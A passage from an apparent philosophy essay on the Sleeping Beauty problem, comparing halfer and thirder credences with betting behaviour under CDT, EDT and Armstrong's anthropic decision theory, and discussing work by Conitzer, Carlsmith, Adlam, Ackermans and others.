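which is highest when f = 1/3. The usual rule for such bets, the Kelly criterion, tells a person with credence 2/3 in Tails to bet exactly this fraction. A CDT halfer bets nothing and misses out on the growth. But an EDT halfer counts two bets after Tails, does the sum above, and also bets a third of her wealth. Changing what Beauty wants from her money doesn't break the tie.

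### Games in which the awakenings interact

James Shaw's Waking Game does break it, and seems to favour halfers. Conitzer (2015) sets out the rules in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* Beauty wakes once after Heads and four times after Tails, and presses Left or Right each time. She may not randomize, and she is sure that she presses the same button at all her other awakenings. After Heads, she gets $400 for Left and $200 for Right. After Tails, she gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses both buttons after Tails, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right.

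Always pressing Left earns $250 on average, and always pressing Right earns $200. But a CDT thirder, whose credence in Heads is 1/5, presses Right. If she presses Left at her other awakenings, she expects $160 from pressing Left now and $180 from pressing Right. If she presses Right at the others, she expects $180 from Left and $200 from Right. An EDT thirder also presses Right, while halfers press Left under either theory.

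The two Beauties who both paid 67p for the coupon now press different buttons. Armstrong's rule of divided responsibility would still make them press the same one. If a thirder gives each Tails awakening a quarter of the payout, Left is worth 1/5 · 400 + 4/5 · 25 = $100 to her and Right only $80. The rule always produces this agreement because SIA multiplies a world's weight by the number of awakenings and the rule divides by the same number. But CDT doesn't recommend the rule here, because a CDT agent considers what difference her own press makes given the other presses, and that may be the whole payout or nothing. A thirder seems to have no reason to use Armstrong's rule except to cancel out her own credence.

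Conitzer doubts that Shaw's game counts against thirding, and shows why with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If she follows CDT and assumes that her other two choices match each other, she gains $100 by pressing Right at this awakening, whichever button she presses at the other two. So she presses Right every time and earns $100 when she could have had $200, and no credence about a coin can explain the difference.

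Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% Beauty plays the game just described, and with probability 1% she instead gets $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty with the correct credence still presses Right, and earns $99 on average. If she has the probabilities backwards, she presses Left and earns $201, even though her credence is clearly mistaken.

The ban on randomizing causes part of the trouble. In the game without a coin, the best plan is to press Right about 15% of the time, which earns about $221. A CDT Beauty who expects to follow this plan at her other awakenings has no reason to change it now. This fits a result of Piccione and Rubinstein that Cooper and colleagues build on. If an agent's choices are linked only to those of exact copies, thirding with CDT is compatible with the plan that was best in advance. It may also be compatible with worse plans, as it is here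 with always pressing Right.

Conitzer gets a clearer result for games he calls additive, in which each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect Beauty's other awakenings. In these games, a CDT thirder always maximizes the expected total as judged in advance, and a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't. Suppose Left pays $3 after Heads and Right pays $2 at each awakening after Tails. The CDT halfer compares $1.50 with $1 and presses Left, although always pressing Right would earn $2 on average. Conitzer thinks this favors thirding but isn't decisive, because a halfer could adopt some form of EDT or say that, once awake, she should act on her present beliefs even if that doesn't serve her Sunday plan.

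To align beliefs and actions, Conitzer suggests a Beauty who gets her reward at once, say in chocolate, and cares only about the next few minutes. If the game is additive, her other awakening makes no difference to her, so CDT and EDT give the same advice. He worries that such a restricted case may not teach us much more than the original puzzle, but it does bear on Armstrong's claim. If the Tails coupon pays out in chocolate, a halfer will pay up to half a bar for the chance of a whole one, and a thirder up to two-thirds. Neither has any reason to multiply or divide by the number of awakenings, so their different credences lead to different prices. Armstrong's 2011 paper counts a similar Beauty, a hedonist who heavily discounts the future, as selfish, so she pays a half. That price rests on a comparison with an average utilitarian, which a thirder has no obvious reason to accept.

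## Whether the credence matters apart from bets

Beauty might want a credence for something other than betting. For example, when she leaves her room, she may wonder which side of the coin she is about to see. Joe Carlsmith argues in *An aside on betting in anthropics* (2021) that this is a different question from how she should bet.

Carlsmith imagines a halfer who follows EDT and counts two losses after Tails, so she won't risk $10 on Heads unless she stands to win $20. She then steps out of her room, as confident that she will see Heads as she would be after any other toss. Carlsmith allows that her confidence may be mistaken, but he doesn't think her bets alone can show this.

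Carlsmith is surprised by how often people adjust their beliefs to get the bets they want. An EDT thirder pays up to 80p for the £1 Tails coupon, as if her credence in Heads were 1/5. A commenter took this as a reason not to separate credences from bets, since a credence seems pointless if it is silly to bet with it. Carlsmith replied that the thirder can keep her credence of 1/3 and bet differently. He compares her to someone who sees money in two transparent boxes but thinks it best to take only one, because a predictor rewards people who do that. That person should take one box, but she needn't persuade herself that the boxes are opaque.

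A possible reply is that Beauty's expectations count twice after Tails, just as her bets do. She leaves the room twice, and each time she is a little pleased or disappointed by the coin. If she cares about both awakenings, she should care about the accuracy of her expectation in each, so expecting is itself a small bet. Carlsmith answers this argument with "Maybe, maybe."

The reply is easier to assess with a scoring rule. Suppose that Beauty states a credence p in Heads each time she wakes, and loses the square of its distance from the truth, counting Heads as 1 and Tails as 0. If she adds up her losses, she expects to lose

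1/2 · (1 − p)² + 1/2 · 2p²,

which is lowest when p = 1/3. If she averages the two losses after Tails, the 2 disappears and the best p is 1/2. So her stated credence depends on whether she adds or averages, as her price for the coupon did. Armstrong might welcome this result. But the calculation already gives Heads a probability of 1/2, and a halfer can say that this is what she believes, while 1/3 is only the number it pays her to state.

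Carlsmith also asks which credences an agent should use when she decides what to commit to in advance. Armstrong has an answer for Beauty, because an outsider knows that the coin is fair. An outsider's probability for the size of the universe is harder to find, because the cosmologists who estimate it already know that they exist and would have to decide how far this knowledge has affected their estimate.

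A commenter on Less Wrong made a related point to Armstrong, that probabilities encode your information about events and are "what you really do expect to see when you look outside". If Beauty could go online, she would find out whether it was Monday, so she can have a credence about what she would find. Armstrong answered with harder cases. Suppose there are ten identical copies of you, nine about to see one thing and the tenth another. You might give the tenth copy's experience a probability of 10%, or 50% if you don't think identical copies are different people. He also asked whether you have a 50% chance of dying if two copies of you are about to merge.

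The commenter agreed that "there are nine copies of me" may be too unclear to have a probability, but thought that "the internet says it's Monday" was clear enough. That seems right in Beauty's case, where nobody doubts how often she wakes or what she would see each time. But an ambiguity remains, which Armstrong noted in 2017, between "I expect to see" something and expecting that someone exactly like me will see it. Beauty is certain that she will see Monday's date at some awakening, but this doesn't tell her how strongly to expect it now. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post on Less Wrong, suggests that anthropic beliefs may be primitive.

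### The Presumptuous Philosopher

An example of Bostrom's shows the difference between betting and believing. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. According to one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and according to the other, a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother. The second theory predicts a trillion trillion times as many observers, so he is almost certain it is true.

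Armstrong points out that this needs an extra assumption. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would give him even odds. Armstrong therefore supposes that there is one in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion, or N, in the larger. Now offer each of them a coupon that pays £1 if the larger universe is real. At a price of £x, a total utilitarian expects to gain

1/2 · N(1 − x) − 1/2 · x,

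so he pays up to N/(N + 1), which is odds of a trillion trillion to one. A selfish philosopher counts only one gain in the larger universe, so he pays up to 1/2, which is even odds. Armstrong sees no paradox in either bet. The altruist's is no odder than any other gamble in which a huge gain outweighs a tiny probability.

However, the selfish philosopher has to be psychologically selfish. If he instead cares only about his own body, and any of the N philosophers was equally likely to be the one in the smaller universe, his expected gain is 1/2 · (1 − x) − 1/2 · x/N, so he also bets at a trillion trillion to one.

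Even if the experiment favours the smaller universe by a million to one, the total utilitarian still bets on the larger one at a million trillion to one. ADT explains why this bet serves his values, but the physicists asked which theory was true. He could decline to answer, or he could give them the outsider's odds of a million to one for the smaller universe. Those odds would be a sensible answer, but they would also be a credence that SIA rejects.

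Carlsmith, who favours SIA, takes questions like the physicists' literally. When he wonders whether there are a vast number of copies of him somewhere, he is asking what kind of world he lives in, not which worlds would give his choices the highest stakes. He adds that in many cases you can't decide how to bet until you have some idea of what is true.

Armstrong separates belief from betting when he discusses the Doomsday argument. According to that argument, we are more likely to be among the humans alive so far if there will not be many more, so we should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Armstrong offers an average utilitarian two coupons. One pays £1 if an event that ensures humanity's survival occurs, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. Suppose the probability is 1/2 and survival would make the total population ten times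 as large. A pound then raises the average only a tenth as much if humanity survives. If a pound in the smaller population is worth 1, the survival coupon is worth 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05, and the other is worth 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1) = 0.275.

She chooses the second coupon, as if she feared doom. Armstrong calls this "just a quirk" of her preferences. But he can say so only because the two events are equally likely, whatever she bets on.

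### Armstrong's change of view

Armstrong changed his mind in *Anthropic probabilities* (2019), where he wrote that anthropic probabilities exist and are the correct answers to several different questions. He had previously assumed that there was only one question. Because SIA and SSA gave different answers to it while ADT always gave a single decision, he had concluded that the decisions were real and the probabilities were not. He now thought that ADT showed which question mattered for the decision. An average utilitarian does best by working out which universe she is in, and a total utilitarian by working out where most of her copies are.

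In 2021 he listed four such questions, all about proportions. The first two are about the share of possible observers, or of possible observers exactly like you, who are in a given situation. For Beauty, the answer to both is 1/3, the share of awakenings that follow Heads. The third is about the average, over the worlds, of the proportion within each world. Its answer is 1/2, the share of runs in which the coin lands Heads.

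The fourth question also averages over worlds, but counts only observers whose experiences exactly match yours. Suppose Beauty notices a fly in her room, which has a 10% chance of happening at each awakening. She sees a fly at least once in 10% of Heads runs and 19% of Tails runs, so Heads accounts for 10/29, or about 34%, of the runs in which she sees one. The answer was 1/2 before she noticed the fly, and it approaches 1/3 with rarer details, although none of these details has anything to do with the coin. Armstrong considers this a defect in the fourth question as a guide to probability, though the question has a definite answer at any given moment.

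Armstrong then added a fifth question, about which action is best, which ADT answers without using the other four. He also found the Presumptuous Philosopher less paradoxical. The philosopher is only saying that if all his possible exact copies guessed they were in the larger universe, hardly any of them would be wrong. The physicists could agree and still not know which theory to believe. One commenter hoped Armstrong would someday add questions about subjective probability to these ones about frequencies.

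Armstrong suggested that the choice between SIA and SSA could also depend on whether you want most of your copies to be correct, or want your copies to be correct in most universes. The commenter dadadarren asked, "What if I just want to be correct", with no thought for other copies. In dadadarren's example, an alien tosses a coin while you sleep. If the coin lands Heads, the alien does nothing. If it lands Tails, the alien splits you in half and completes each half, so two of you wake up. dadadarren expects that if you went through this many times, you would experience about as many Heads as Tails.

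Armstrong replied that Beauty's score depends on whether she counts experiments or guesses. But dadadarren said that "my guesses" needs no definition, because each of us knows our own guesses directly, and proposed keeping a personal tally. Armstrong accepted this as a valid way to keep score, adding only that other ways give other answers.

The tally doesn't favour halfers as clearly as dadadarren suggests. Suppose that every copy goes through the procedure each night with its own coin. If you follow one body, say the one that keeps the left half at each split, it sees Tails about half the time. But each Tails doubles the number of people who remember it, so after many nights most copies have tallies that are about two-thirds Tails. To predict your own tally, you would already need to know how to count your copies. A commenter on the 2019 post similarly hoped to settle the matter by memory,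 since tiny acts of copying must be happening to us all the time. Armstrong asked which of these acts could be large enough to matter.

### How to model "this awakening"

In *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* (2024), a writer called Ape in the coat objects to all views on which both answers are correct, observing that people accept such explanations without changing their minds. They agree that the other side has answered some other question, and conclude that their own side has answered the real one.

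The post illustrates this with a machine devised by Berry Groisman. The machine tosses a coin, puts one green ball in a box after Heads or two red balls after Tails, and repeats this many times. The probability that it puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, but the probability of drawing a green ball from the full box is 1/3. Groisman thinks halfers are talking about the first event and thirders about the second.

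Ape in the coat replies that one toss determines Beauty's whole schedule, so her awakening isn't drawn from a box filled by many experiments. A halfer would therefore want the machine to toss once and then draw one ball, while a thirder would want it to draw both balls after Tails. They still disagree about whether to treat "this awakening" as a random choice among three awakenings or as the result of one toss with two outcomes. Ape in the coat thinks at least one side must be wrong.

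Several commenters disagreed. One answered that probability theory gives different results under different sampling assumptions, and that none of these need be objectively correct. After Tails, both awakenings happen, so no fact about the world singles one out. Beauty's answer could depend on whether she cares about being correct at each awakening or once per coin toss. Another commenter compared the choice to asking which dollar leaves a bank account when you spend one. The account is just a number, so there is no particular dollar to identify.

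These replies show that choosing one awakening at random may be the wrong model. But the coin did land either heads or tails, and Beauty still needs to know how confident to be in each.

In *Beauty and the Bets*, Ape in the coat agrees with Armstrong that halfers and thirders can reach the same odds, but concludes that bets are a poor guide to probability. Ape in the coat prefers to count the extra awakening in the value of the bet rather than in the probability, because a thirder has to keep revising what her bets are worth. Suppose that on Sunday she bets on Heads at even odds, to be settled on Wednesday. When she wakes, her credence in Heads is 1/3, so the bet looks bad and she seems to have a reason to pay a small fee to cancel it. To avoid losing that fee in every experiment, she has to halve the value of the bet at each Tails awakening. This is awkward, but a commenter replied that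 probabilities and values both belong to our map of the world, so one way of dividing them may only be more convenient than another.

### Whether rules of belief can settle the credence

Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) develops the idea that some of these credences only record what we care about. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially self-locating. You actually woke at only one time, and your body's need for sleep helped determine it, so you can base your credences on that need. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if all the people or moments you might be exist in the same possible world. Suppose that while you sleep, someone destroys your body and creates seven duplicates, each with a different hair colour. On waking, you don't know your hair colour, but no process put you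 in one duplicate rather than another.

Adlam argues that no way of assigning pure self-locating credences is rationally compelled. *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), Adlam's summary of the argument, considers seven duplicates, one of whom has red hair, and adds that the red-haired one will die soon after the experiment. If you were one of the seven, you might then bet in a way that benefits only the other six, as if you were certain that your hair wasn't red. Your betting credences follow from your decision about whose winnings count, and no experiment could correct them.

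This covers the bets but seems incomplete, because a person who woke up in that experiment would have good reason to dread looking in a mirror. Deciding not to count the red-haired duplicate's winnings would hardly reassure her. Adlam therefore argues separately that rules of belief don't fix the credence either. The obvious rule, giving each duplicate 1/7, depends on how you divide up the possibilities. With a die, you could give 1/2 each to "one" and "not one". We prefer six equal faces because of how people make and throw dice, and no comparable process assigned you to a duplicate. Adlam could say that the dread is natural but has no single correct strength.

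Beauty's case mixes ordinary uncertainty about whether the coin landed Heads or Tails with purely self-locating uncertainty about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, given Tails. Adlam mostly sets such mixed cases aside, but favours the double-halfer answer in a footnote. This fits the rest of the view. The coin fixes Beauty's credence in Heads at 1/2, she may divide the Tails half between the two days as she likes, and she doesn't learn how the coin landed by learning the day. Armstrong's original scepticism would then be right about the day but not about the coin. A thirder need not accept this, because it assumes that Beauty should assign credences to the worlds first and to her place in them afterwards. Armstrong pointed out in 2017 that this order leads to 1/2 and the reverse order to 1/3.

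Other philosophers still argue for an answer from rules of belief alone. Ackermans (2026) argues in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, without mentioning bets, that Lewis's position is inconsistent. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming, early on both Monday and Tuesday. As in Lewis's description, the researchers erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, so she doesn't know in the dream which day it is.

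Lewis relied on the usual halfer argument that waking up gives Beauty no relevant evidence about the coin. While she dreams, she has no more evidence than that, so her credence in Heads should still be 1/2. But some of it must go to Heads-and-Tuesday, because she would have the dream then too. Her credence in Heads-and-Monday, h, is therefore below 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out Heads-and-Tuesday and updates in the usual way:

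P(Heads) = h / (h + 1/2),

which is less than 1/2. If she gave each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of 1/4 while dreaming, the result is 1/3.

A Lewisian could reject the last step on the grounds that Beauty can learn that it isn't Heads-and-Tuesday but can never learn that it is, because she would be asleep. Ackermans answers with a case in which you don't know which day of June it is and someone tosses a coin. If it lands Heads, you die within five seconds, unless it is June 1. You survive. The usual rule then gives a credence of 1/31 that it is June 1 and the coin landed Heads, while the rule needed to defend Lewis's view gives 1/2, which is absurd.

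A Lewisian could also object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that she would have had the dream however the coin landed, so remembering it gives her no evidence about the coin. A Beauty who didn't dream could work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. This seems persuasive, though it assumes that only evidence determines which credences are rational.

Wolfgang Schwarz defended Lewis's view in 2025 with a rule that selects the credence Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to be most accurate on average over the later occasions when she applies it. Ackermans finds that the rule's answer depends on when the researchers erase her memory. It is 1/2 if they do so only after Tails, as Schwarz assumed, but 1/3 in Lewis's version and 3/7 in Elga's, because the average can include her beliefs on Wednesday. Ackermans repairs the rule so that it gives 1/2 in all three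 versions. But if Beauty also considers how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, one standard measure of accuracy gives about 0.42.

The dream argument against Lewis doesn't require equal credences for the two days, so Adlam's doubts about that rule don't affect it. They do affect the further step to 1/3, which relies on the rule. A dreamer who was 90% confident that it was Monday, whichever way the coin landed, would wake with a credence in Heads of about 47%, not 1/3. Adlam could also reject the updating step and keep 1/2 throughout, since in Adlam's view we aren't compelled to adopt any rule for updating pure self-locating credences. Ackermans grants that the argument doesn't refute double-halfers, but thinks they have problems of their own.

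Armstrong's later view would make Lewis's answer less of a mistake. In *Anthropic probabilities*, he says that changing which observers you count changes the question, so the dreamer, who counts dreams, and Lewis's Beauty, who counts only awakenings, could both be right. Ackermans could reply that both are asking about the same coin.
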